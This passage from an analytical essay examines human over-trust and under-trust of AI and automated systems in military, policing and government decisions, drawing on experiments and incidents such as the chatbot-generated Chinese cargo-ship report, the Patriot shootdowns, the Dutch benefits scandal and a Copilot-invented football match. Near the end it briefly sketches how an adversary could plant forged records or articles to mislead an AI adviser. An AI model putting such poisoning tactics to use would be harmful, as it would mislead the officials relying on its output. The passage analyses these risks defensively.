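### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI made them harder to mislead. This is plausible, but several other explanations fit the results about as well.

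The simplest explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, which is hardly better than guessing, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to her first answer. A difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and all attended an American academy, while the civilians were 43% male and came from nine countries.

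The two surveys also took place three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the aircraft task hadn't changed and the average person still knew little about AI. The unchanged task is a fair point, but the claim about knowledge is less convincing for university-educated people under 25, who probably learned a good deal about chatbots' mistakes in that time.

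Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the result. The cadets' AI background scores averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, almost exactly where Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve peaks. If AI background alone determined how easily people are swayed, the cadets should have been unusually easy to sway. AI background also made no significant difference in the model of wrong-advice rounds.

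General trust in AI doesn't explain the difference either. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. An organisation that measured only overall trust would have had no warning that one group followed wrong advice about twice as often as the other.

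Cadets did pay more attention than civilians to what the survey told them about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Using evidence of reliability in this way is a large part of calibrated trust, and it is probably the most encouraging result in the study. But the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets gave its advice more weight than it deserved. An adversary who corrupts a system after it has passed its tests would benefit from the same habit.

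Defense One's headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, since the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Horowitz was more cautious, telling the publication that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. To find out whether training works, researchers would need to randomly assign some soldiers to it and compare their test results with those of the rest.

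### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, examines decisions closer to those that worry critics of military AI. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged possible strikes based on intelligence from the software or from human officers.

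In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is valuable evidence because the sample is large and military, and because the task resembles a real one. It answers a narrower question than the cadet study, however. Kahn and colleagues knew which advice was wrong and could count how often people followed it. The Israeli comparison shows whether people treat software differently from human officers, and they could do that while trusting both too much. Suppose officers approved 90% of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 80% of those that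 software recommended. They would appear averse to the software, but if only half of its recommendations were sound, they would still be approving far too many of them. (These percentages are invented.)

Greater caution about the software may also be justified. A soldier who has reason to think AI makes more mistakes, or stranger ones, is right to hesitate before a strike that could kill many civilians.

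When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and AI intelligence disappeared. According to a reader's summary posted under *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, this information was three items of source data shown with each strike in the second experiment. If every participant in that experiment saw the data, the evidence for its effect comes from comparing two separate experiments, which is less reliable than randomly choosing which participants see the data.

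A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, though the abstract may be right to describe the effect of this information as "more thoughtful evaluations". Source data helps if it lets people recognise a bad recommendation, but if it only makes every recommendation look better supported, people will approve more of the bad ones too. The experiments with altered explanations described earlier suggest that the second outcome is a real danger when an adversary controls what appears on the screen.

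According to the reader's summary, men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. If so, two officers could respond differently to the same recommendation for reasons unrelated to their trust in the software.

### Very quick approvals in Gaza

The Israeli findings are hard to reconcile with some reporting on the war in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine, which alleged that the Israeli military used AI to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input. The investigation also alleged that personnel ignored the system's 10% false positive rate, especially early in the war. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports that many operators approved the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

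Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, so commanders could set the score above which someone became a target.

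The two accounts differ about who was responsible, but they overlap. If a commander decides that a score above some threshold is good enough, an operator may approve a target in 20 seconds because she is following that rule, even if she doesn't trust the software at all. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn at the end of their paper that standard procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to senior officers' decisions rather than to the operator's automation bias. Teaching operators to be sceptical achieves little if their orders don't let them act on their doubts.

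None of this establishes how long a typical approval took. The public evidence is mainly journalists' interviews and the military's responses, which outsiders cannot check against a log of decisions. The experiment by Shereshevsky and his colleagues can't settle the question either, because it shows how people respond to a replica, not what a unit did in a war.

According to the NZ Herald, several Israeli officers had long worried that the speed of machine learning concealed underlying flaws, and reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A leader who reads such a report can't be averse to the algorithm behind it, because she doesn't know she is relying on one. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, were cautious because they knew when their intelligence came from software.

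### What senior officers look for

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military will draw many of its generals and admirals. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random so that the researcher can measure how much each feature affects the ratings. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. Each scenario specified, among other things, what the technology did, how precise it was, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

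Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. Converted back to the survey's five-point scale, average trust was about 3.4 for moderately precise AI and 3.8 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes, more when it was not fully autonomous, and more when international rules governed it. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, emphasises that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. That is compatible with these ratings, but the averages are slightly above the neutral score of 3, so it may be fairer to describe officers as mildly trusting, with conditions, than as sceptical.

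These officers seem to want the right things from AI, and when Lushenko repeated a scenario, they gave the same rating 87% of the time. But rating imaginary technology is different from making decisions about real advice. The survey also told officers exactly how precise the AI was. In practice they would have to rely on a supplier's figure or an old test result, which might stay the same while an adversary made the system worse. Like the cadets, they may respond well to evidence of reliability without being able to tell whether it is still accurate.

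### Soldiers who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in the Australian Army's journal, reports an experiment that measured behaviour. In 2024, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person came near the soldiers carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those AI software would add, which were sometimes wrong, and the others had no labels.

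The labels, whether correct or wrong, made no significant difference to how often participants made the right decision.

Participants could have used the software's help. In one of the two sets of clips, they did much worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of these clips participants made the right decision more than 90% of the time for the rifle but only about 30% of the time for the camera. That would mean they often shot someone who posed no threat, and a correct label did little to prevent it. The result is less reassuring than it first appears, because participants who ignored the software avoided its errors but still made their own.

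Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some of them to disregard the labels. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they see with their own eyes, and the labels mostly named things that were already visible. The experiment was also fairly small, with fewer than 1,000 decisions split across four analyses, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result is good evidence that labels do not always dominate a soldier's judgement, but only weak evidence that they have no influence.

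The study is relevant to training because warning people that a system can fail is probably the cheapest form of training. But if the warning leads them to discard all of the system's advice, including advice that would have stopped them from shooting a person with a camera, it replaces over-trust with under-trust.

### Officials who follow advice they agree with

Police officers in the Netherlands were more selective. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, software that forecasts where or when crime is likely. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not change their trust in the system.

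This pattern offers some protection against bad advice, because an officer who knows the area may reject a recommendation that makes no sense. But it offers none when the officer shares the software's mistake, because the recommendation then seems right. Other experiments, on decisions about teachers, illustrate the problem. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not defer to an algorithm's prediction more than to a human expert's, but they were inclined to follow either kind when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform badly.

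The Dutch result also makes it harder to generalize about explanations, since extra information seems to have mattered to Israeli soldiers but not to Dutch police. One possible reason is that the police already had their own view, whereas the soldiers had little to go on beyond what the system displayed. Another is that the soldiers saw facts about a target, which they could assess, while the police saw an account of how an algorithm reached its answer, which may not have given them anything to assess. Neither study was designed to test these ideas.

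### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The same person could switch answers often, rarely follow wrong advice, approve fewer strikes when software recommends them, and still report fairly high trust in AI. These results are compatible, so it is a mistake to tally them as evidence for either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

How much people rely on AI seems to depend a good deal on whether they can check its advice. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Both groups mostly relied on their own judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time. Lavender's users were much less able to check than any of these participants, because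 nobody can tell from a name and a score whether a person is a militant.

Time pressure probably has the same effect, although the evidence is thin. The harder aircraft rounds changed both the time limit and the visibility, so we can't tell which change made people more willing to switch. No experiment asked military personnel to approve targets for a whole shift while more targets queued up.

The results for collateral damage suggest that higher stakes may make people more cautious, but the stakes in a survey are hypothetical. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the page for the Israeli project, describes it as an experimental survey. A participant who rejects a strike in a survey faces no consequences. In a war, an officer who rejects a sound recommendation may let the enemy kill members of her own unit, and she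 may have to explain herself to a commander who wants more targets. Real stakes could therefore make people more careful or less so. One reader of Schneier's post also wondered whether the Israeli personnel were more cautious because they knew that researchers were studying them, a reasonable worry about all of these experiments.

Experience with the system may be the most important difference. Participants used an unfamiliar system for perhaps a dozen decisions. Maven's first users also dismissed it until they had used it for a while. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for soldiers, studies of new users will tend to find too much aversion, and the danger of over-trust will grow after months of good results. I expect this applies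 to many of Maven's current users, but nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

### No adversary in any of the experiments

None of these studies included deliberate manipulation over time. The wrong advice in the aircraft surveys was random, and the wrong labels in the Australian clips were part of a fixed design. Nobody gave soldiers a reliable system, let them get used to it and then corrupted it. The nearest equivalent is the trivia experiment described earlier, in which an AI assistant turned hostile after ten honest rounds, but its participants were students.

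An adversary would also avoid the conditions in which soldiers did well. The 8.3% figure for cadets comes from rounds in which they could check the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because participants couldn't verify the answer, but someone planting false labels would choose those cases. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind an attacker needs to hide a missile launcher, because it gave participants no chance to act when the AI was silent.

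If officials scrutinise advice that surprises them and accept advice that fits their expectations, as the police experiment suggests, an adversary could also plant falsehoods that officials already half believe. An analyst who thinks a road is a supply route will probably question a label marking its lorries as civilian, but is much less likely to question one marking a civilian lorry as military.

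## What has over-trust cost armed forces and governments?

Outside the laboratory, people who acted on wrong computer output have nearly boarded a foreign ship, shot down friendly aircraft, driven families into debt and banned football supporters from a match. Nobody has shown that an adversary was behind any of these cases. Official inquiries examined three of them, but the account of the fourth and most recent relies on anonymous sources.

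### The Chinese cargo ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays what CNN's sources said happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the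 report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

From what has been said publicly, this was an error and not an attack. The account rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN's request for comment. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's actual cargo or destination, although some retellings say it was bound for Iran. The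 outline seems believable, but outsiders can't check how close the military came to boarding, and one source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who read the chatbot's answer in a chat window would know what it was and might ask to see the manifest. A standard intelligence report looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, and military decision-makers are used to relying on such reports. The analyst put the answer into that format, which hid its origin without adding any evidence. The commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they trusted the report as they had trusted earlier ones in the same format, rather than over-trusting AI as such.

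The claim also deserved a check because such cargoes are rare. As with the hostile vehicles in the earlier example, most alerts about nuclear cargoes would probably be false even if the chatbot seldom made mistakes, unless the military had other reasons to suspect this ship. Taking an hour to read the manifest would have done far less harm than boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

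Officials found the error in time, but I don't find this very reassuring, because they found it so late and because few reports lead to anything as dramatic as an armed boarding. The military may examine its most dangerous decisions with care, but a false report that merely moved a ship down a list of priorities would probably never get a second look. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community.

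No change of procedure in response to the incident appears to be public. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Gulf News cautions that the senators' material does not independently establish that either failure occurred.

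### Patriot missiles in 2003

The best official evidence on over-trust in a military system is more than 20 years old and concerns Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can launch missiles at them. In 2003 Patriot used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but its crews had much the same problem as the analyst with a minute per vehicle.

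On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators had little access to the wider picture of what was flying nearby.

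The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

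The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the war the designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once and a hesitant crew would be too slow. In Iraq, though, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every hostile missile. If the software misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would report about as many false threats as real ones.

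The crews had some reason to trust the system, since the board counted all nine engagements of enemy missiles as successes. But they or their trainers were wrong to also trust it to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, which it did much less well. Trust was not the only cause of the deaths. The same trusting crew might well have held fire if it had had working identification equipment and a full view of the air traffic.

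The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a better shared picture of the airspace and more control for operators. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents, also urged the Army to rethink the operators' role and to train them to supervise an automated system, which is harder than learning its controls.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

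The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model, trained on past cases, to score parents' applications for childcare benefits, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had considered whether applicants held Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewing officials received no explanation of the scores.

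An official in that position cannot really check the model, because she doesn't know why it flagged the file. She can only search the file for something wrong, and a year of childcare paperwork often lacks a signature or proof that the parents made some small payment. The authority then often demanded the whole benefit back, not just the disputed part, and many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

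A parliamentary inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and described a political climate in which stopping fraud came before treating people fairly. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

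The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since set out to compensate tens of thousands of parents. The highest administrative court had already abandoned its strict reading of the repayment rule in 2019. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

The model was only part of the problem in what people often call an algorithm scandal. Fraud teams picked out many of the families without it, in some cases by investigating everyone who used the same childcare agency, and the repayment rule would have ruined people however officials had selected them. It is hard to say how much of the harm would have happened without the model, which selected whose paperwork got close attention, partly by nationality. A false alarm in the vehicle example takes up a minute of the analyst's time, but in the Netherlands it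 could lead to a family losing its home, and nobody had built the checking process with that risk in mind.

### A football match that never took place

On the advice of West Midlands Police, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from its November 2025 match against Aston Villa. The police had sound intelligence that the match was high-risk, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves". They had still planned to admit the visiting supporters until they assessed the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.

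*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, lists eight inaccuracies in a police force's written report to a safety advisory group. One was a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never happened. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that this claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. The report also wrongly said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom pro-Palestinian attackers had apparently thrown in.

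The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry report, found that Copilot had also supplied some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam, though the report does not list them all.

| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the group | Known AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Oral briefing | None |
| 10 | Letter justifying a ban | Some of the claims about Amsterdam |
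| 16 | Oral briefing, after which the group decided on the ban | None |
| 24 | Written report for a fresh look at the decision | The West Ham match and some of the claims about Amsterdam |

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it reached the group eight days later. The false claims about Amsterdam could have contributed. Cooke says that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but that the commanders would have had them in mind when making their recommendation. But the force had already asked the group on 8 October to review whether away supporters should attend, and the group's chair wrote the next day to ask for a clearer rationale. The police seem to have favoured a ban before they had most of the written case for it.

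Cooke and the committee both conclude that confirmation bias played a part: the force gave too much weight to information that fitted what it already believed. The police officers in the Dutch experiment described earlier did something similar when they followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Copilot was one source of errors that fitted the force's beliefs, but the force made others without it. For example, the written report said 5,000 Dutch police were deployed, but the Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 officers only in connection with an Israeli match in Paris.

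Several checks were missing. Some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The only officer at the key video call with the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The advisory group did not test the claims about Amsterdam, although official accounts of the disorder were available.

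The force also struggled to trace its own error. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But it found that others in the force knew by the time he gave evidence in January. Further evidence suggested that the use of Copilot had been unauthorised.

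The ban badly damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, though much of that damage came from the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives and would have happened without AI. Guildford has since left his post. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings* reports that the force suspended its use of Copilot and started a programme to rebuild trust, including antisemitism training for all staff.

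### Why nobody checked

Time pressure explains the military cases better than the civil ones. It is a good explanation for the Patriot case and may also have contributed to the cargo-ship report. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports quickly, and in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to make AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff. In the civil cases, there was more time to catch the errors. The Dutch tax authority had years to notice what it was doing. West Midlands Police had more than a week between the decision to ban supporters and the written report, and anyone could have disproved the West Ham claim in a minute with a fixture list.

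Human review existed in all four cases, at least on paper. The Birmingham report passed through a researcher, a commander and the most senior level of the force before it reached the advisory group. If four reviewers each catch half of all errors independently, one error in 16 gets past them. If only the first reviewer checks and the other three rely on that check, half of all errors get through. Adding more senior people who also rely on it catches no more errors and may make things worse, because a claim that several senior officers have approved looks more reliable to the next reader. The committee understood why the group had not wanted to second-guess the police, but still thought it should have challenged them.

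People also skip a check more easily when it is somebody else's job. The elected commissioner who oversees West Midlands Police told MPs that the advisory group was accountable for the ban and that it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". But the group relied on the police for its facts. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, found that many of the force's policies did not define responsibilities clearly enough, that its guidance on managing information was out of date, and that poor record keeping contributed to many of its other weaknesses. The auditors did not examine the football case itself, and they judged the force's controls to be reasonable overall. Similarly, American officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how staff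 must verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

There is weaker evidence that staff lose the ability to check AI outputs. CNN's veteran officials worried that younger analysts used to AI may trust it too readily. They may be right, but experienced people say this about many new tools, and none of the four inquiries or reports measured it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays Jack Shanahan's account of how targeting withered as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If so, the decline began before AI could have caused it. AI may still make it worse, since a commander with fast software has less reason to rebuild a team of specialists, and nobody notices their absence until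 the software is wrong.

The Patriot case suggests that some staff never learn to check a system, rather than forgetting how. The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust theirs. The Dutch officials could not have questioned their model's scores, however skilled they were. Blaming individuals for automation bias would miss most of these problems, although individuals did make choices. The analyst who sent out the cargo-ship report, for example, could have reread the manifest.

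### What an adversary could have done

An adversary who wanted a confrontation between the United States and China could have tried to cause the same report that the analyst produced by accident. The chatbot used both open and classified sources, so a forged shipping record or a planted article about an obscure vessel might have been enough to mislead it. The standard format would then have hidden both the planted source and the use of the chatbot.

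In Birmingham, someone who wanted the ban could have published a false account of trouble at a foreign match and waited for a police researcher to look it up. Chatbots do badly on narrow topics such as minor matches abroad, and the force was inclined to believe the worst about the visiting supporters. In the Netherlands, a criminal gang that learned what raised a risk score could have designed its applications to score low, and officials would have spent their time on honest families.

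It is much harder to say how often such attempts would succeed. Accidental errors can affect any question, but an attacker has to predict which ship an analyst will ask about, plant something that the software will find, and hope that nobody checks the manifest. None of the four cases shows how often any of those steps would succeed. They show that a false claim can spread far within an organisation, but offer almost no evidence about how easily an outsider could put it there.

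Manipulation can't be completely ruled out in these cases either. No public account of the cargo-ship incident mentions a search for tampering, so hallucination is the most likely explanation for the error but hasn't been confirmed.

These are also the failures that people noticed, because aircraft took off, pilots died, families protested or a newspaper telephoned the Dutch police. An adversary would prefer a falsehood with no visible consequences. If the chatbot had mistaken real weapons components for pump parts, no boarding party would have assembled and nobody would have had a reason to reread the report.

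## What does lost trust cost, and can an adversary cause it on purpose?

The Patriot crews in Iraq acted on incorrect output, but ignoring correct output can do just as much harm. An adversary who can't corrupt a system may still gain if its users stop trusting it.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used radar to track aircraft and ships, and recorded what it tracked. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

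According to the recordings, the airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had announced this over the internal circuit at every opportunity, although his console would have shown the altitude rising. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at his console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" and that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

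The crew also believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. This mistake began when an operator picked up a military identification signal on a separate device. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the device kept listening to the area where he had first pointed it. Another crew member then added an F-14 label to the large screens, and that label was the one false item Aegis was displaying by the end.

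The design of the displays contributed to the error. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on the smaller consoles. The captain did not normally read his own console because he thought his operators were better at it. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than a minute to make his final decision.

A later explanation puts more of the blame on the computers. The airliner began as track 4474 and became track 4131 when the Vincennes adopted another ship's number for it. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says that the captain asked about 4474, which by then belonged to an American jet descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. The article is a weak source, but there is some support for it in the inquiry's log, which records that a British ship reused the number and that someone on the Vincennes briefly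 selected the second aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its real speed was about 380.

Nobody told the inquiry that they distrusted Aegis. The crew neglected a correct reading because they were busy, frightened and listening to each other, so the case shows the harm that disregarding a sound system can do but offers little evidence of how people behave after losing faith in one. It is also unclear whether the error changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and this one had not answered repeated warnings.

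### Terrain warnings that pilots switch off

Airline pilots have a better reason to disregard a safety system. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and alert the crew to pull up if a collision looks likely. IATA, the airlines' trade association, points out that these systems depend on satellite positioning. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position, so a crew can get an urgent warning about a mountain hundreds of miles away.

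In September 2024 OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, published a report by an industry-wide working group of 950 people, announced in *GPS Spoofing* (2024). The group's greatest safety concern was the terrain warning system, which it found does not work properly after spoofing, even once the real signal returns. It called the number of false alerts "astounding" and saw people increasingly treating the risk as normal. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) suggested that crews with an approved procedure switch off the system's look-ahead function at cruising altitude to prevent false alerts.

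This advice is sensible because no mountain reaches 35,000 feet, so any terrain warning at that height is false. But the crew may later forget to switch the function back on before descending, or switch it on and find that it still has the wrong position. Pilots who have heard twenty false warnings also have good reason to doubt a genuine one, and may spend a few seconds wondering whether to believe it when they are too close to a hillside to have time to check.

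The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that spoofing affected a few dozen flights a day in February 2024 and more than 1,100 a day by August. The Irish Times' *‘You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems.’* (2025) cites 983 cases among Dutch pilots in the first ten months of that year, or about three a day. The vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association told the paper that spoofing could cause false warnings and, just as dangerously, prevent real ones.

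It is hard to say how much this has reduced safety. RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024) reports a poll of 2,000 flight crew in which 70% described their concern about safety as very high or extreme. Aviation-safety officials told the Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. Both could be right, because pilots may be noticing a safety margin shrink before it causes accidents. However, people who answer a poll about spoofing are probably more worried than most flight crew.

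Airline pilots' distrust of their instruments seems to be an unintended result of armies disrupting satellite navigation for their own purposes. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry, says that civil flights are not the direct targets and are affected mainly because they pass over or near conflict zones. An adversary who wanted to cause this distrust could presumably do so with the same transmitters.

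### The price of going back to manual work

People who stop trusting a system usually have to do its work themselves. The US Air Force has published results that allow a rough estimate of what is lost as a result. Its DASH experiments, held in Las Vegas in 2025, compared software with military personnel on battle management problems.

In the third experiment, American, Canadian and British personnel drew up courses of action, such as a plan to launch a long-range strike or move aircraft to another base. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes per plan and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. The table shows the time per valid plan, counting the software's time as a full minute. The ten-minute check in the last row is an invented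 figure.

| Method | Time per plan | Share valid | Time per valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 19 minutes | 48% | 40 minutes |
| Best tool, unchecked | 1 minute | 97% | 1 minute |
| Best tool, with a ten-minute check of every plan | 11 minutes | 97% | 11 minutes |

On these figures, a team that abandons the tool takes about 40 times as long to produce a valid plan. A team that keeps it and checks everything takes 11 times as long as before, but is still more than three times as fast as people working alone. An adversary would have to push the share of valid plans below about 28% to make the checked tool slower than manual work. That assumes the checks catch every bad plan, which is optimistic if the adversary designs them to pass.

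These figures probably exaggerate the software's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, gave them about 20 pages of new material and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data in advance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drawing up courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The figures also compare the best tool with typical human performance.

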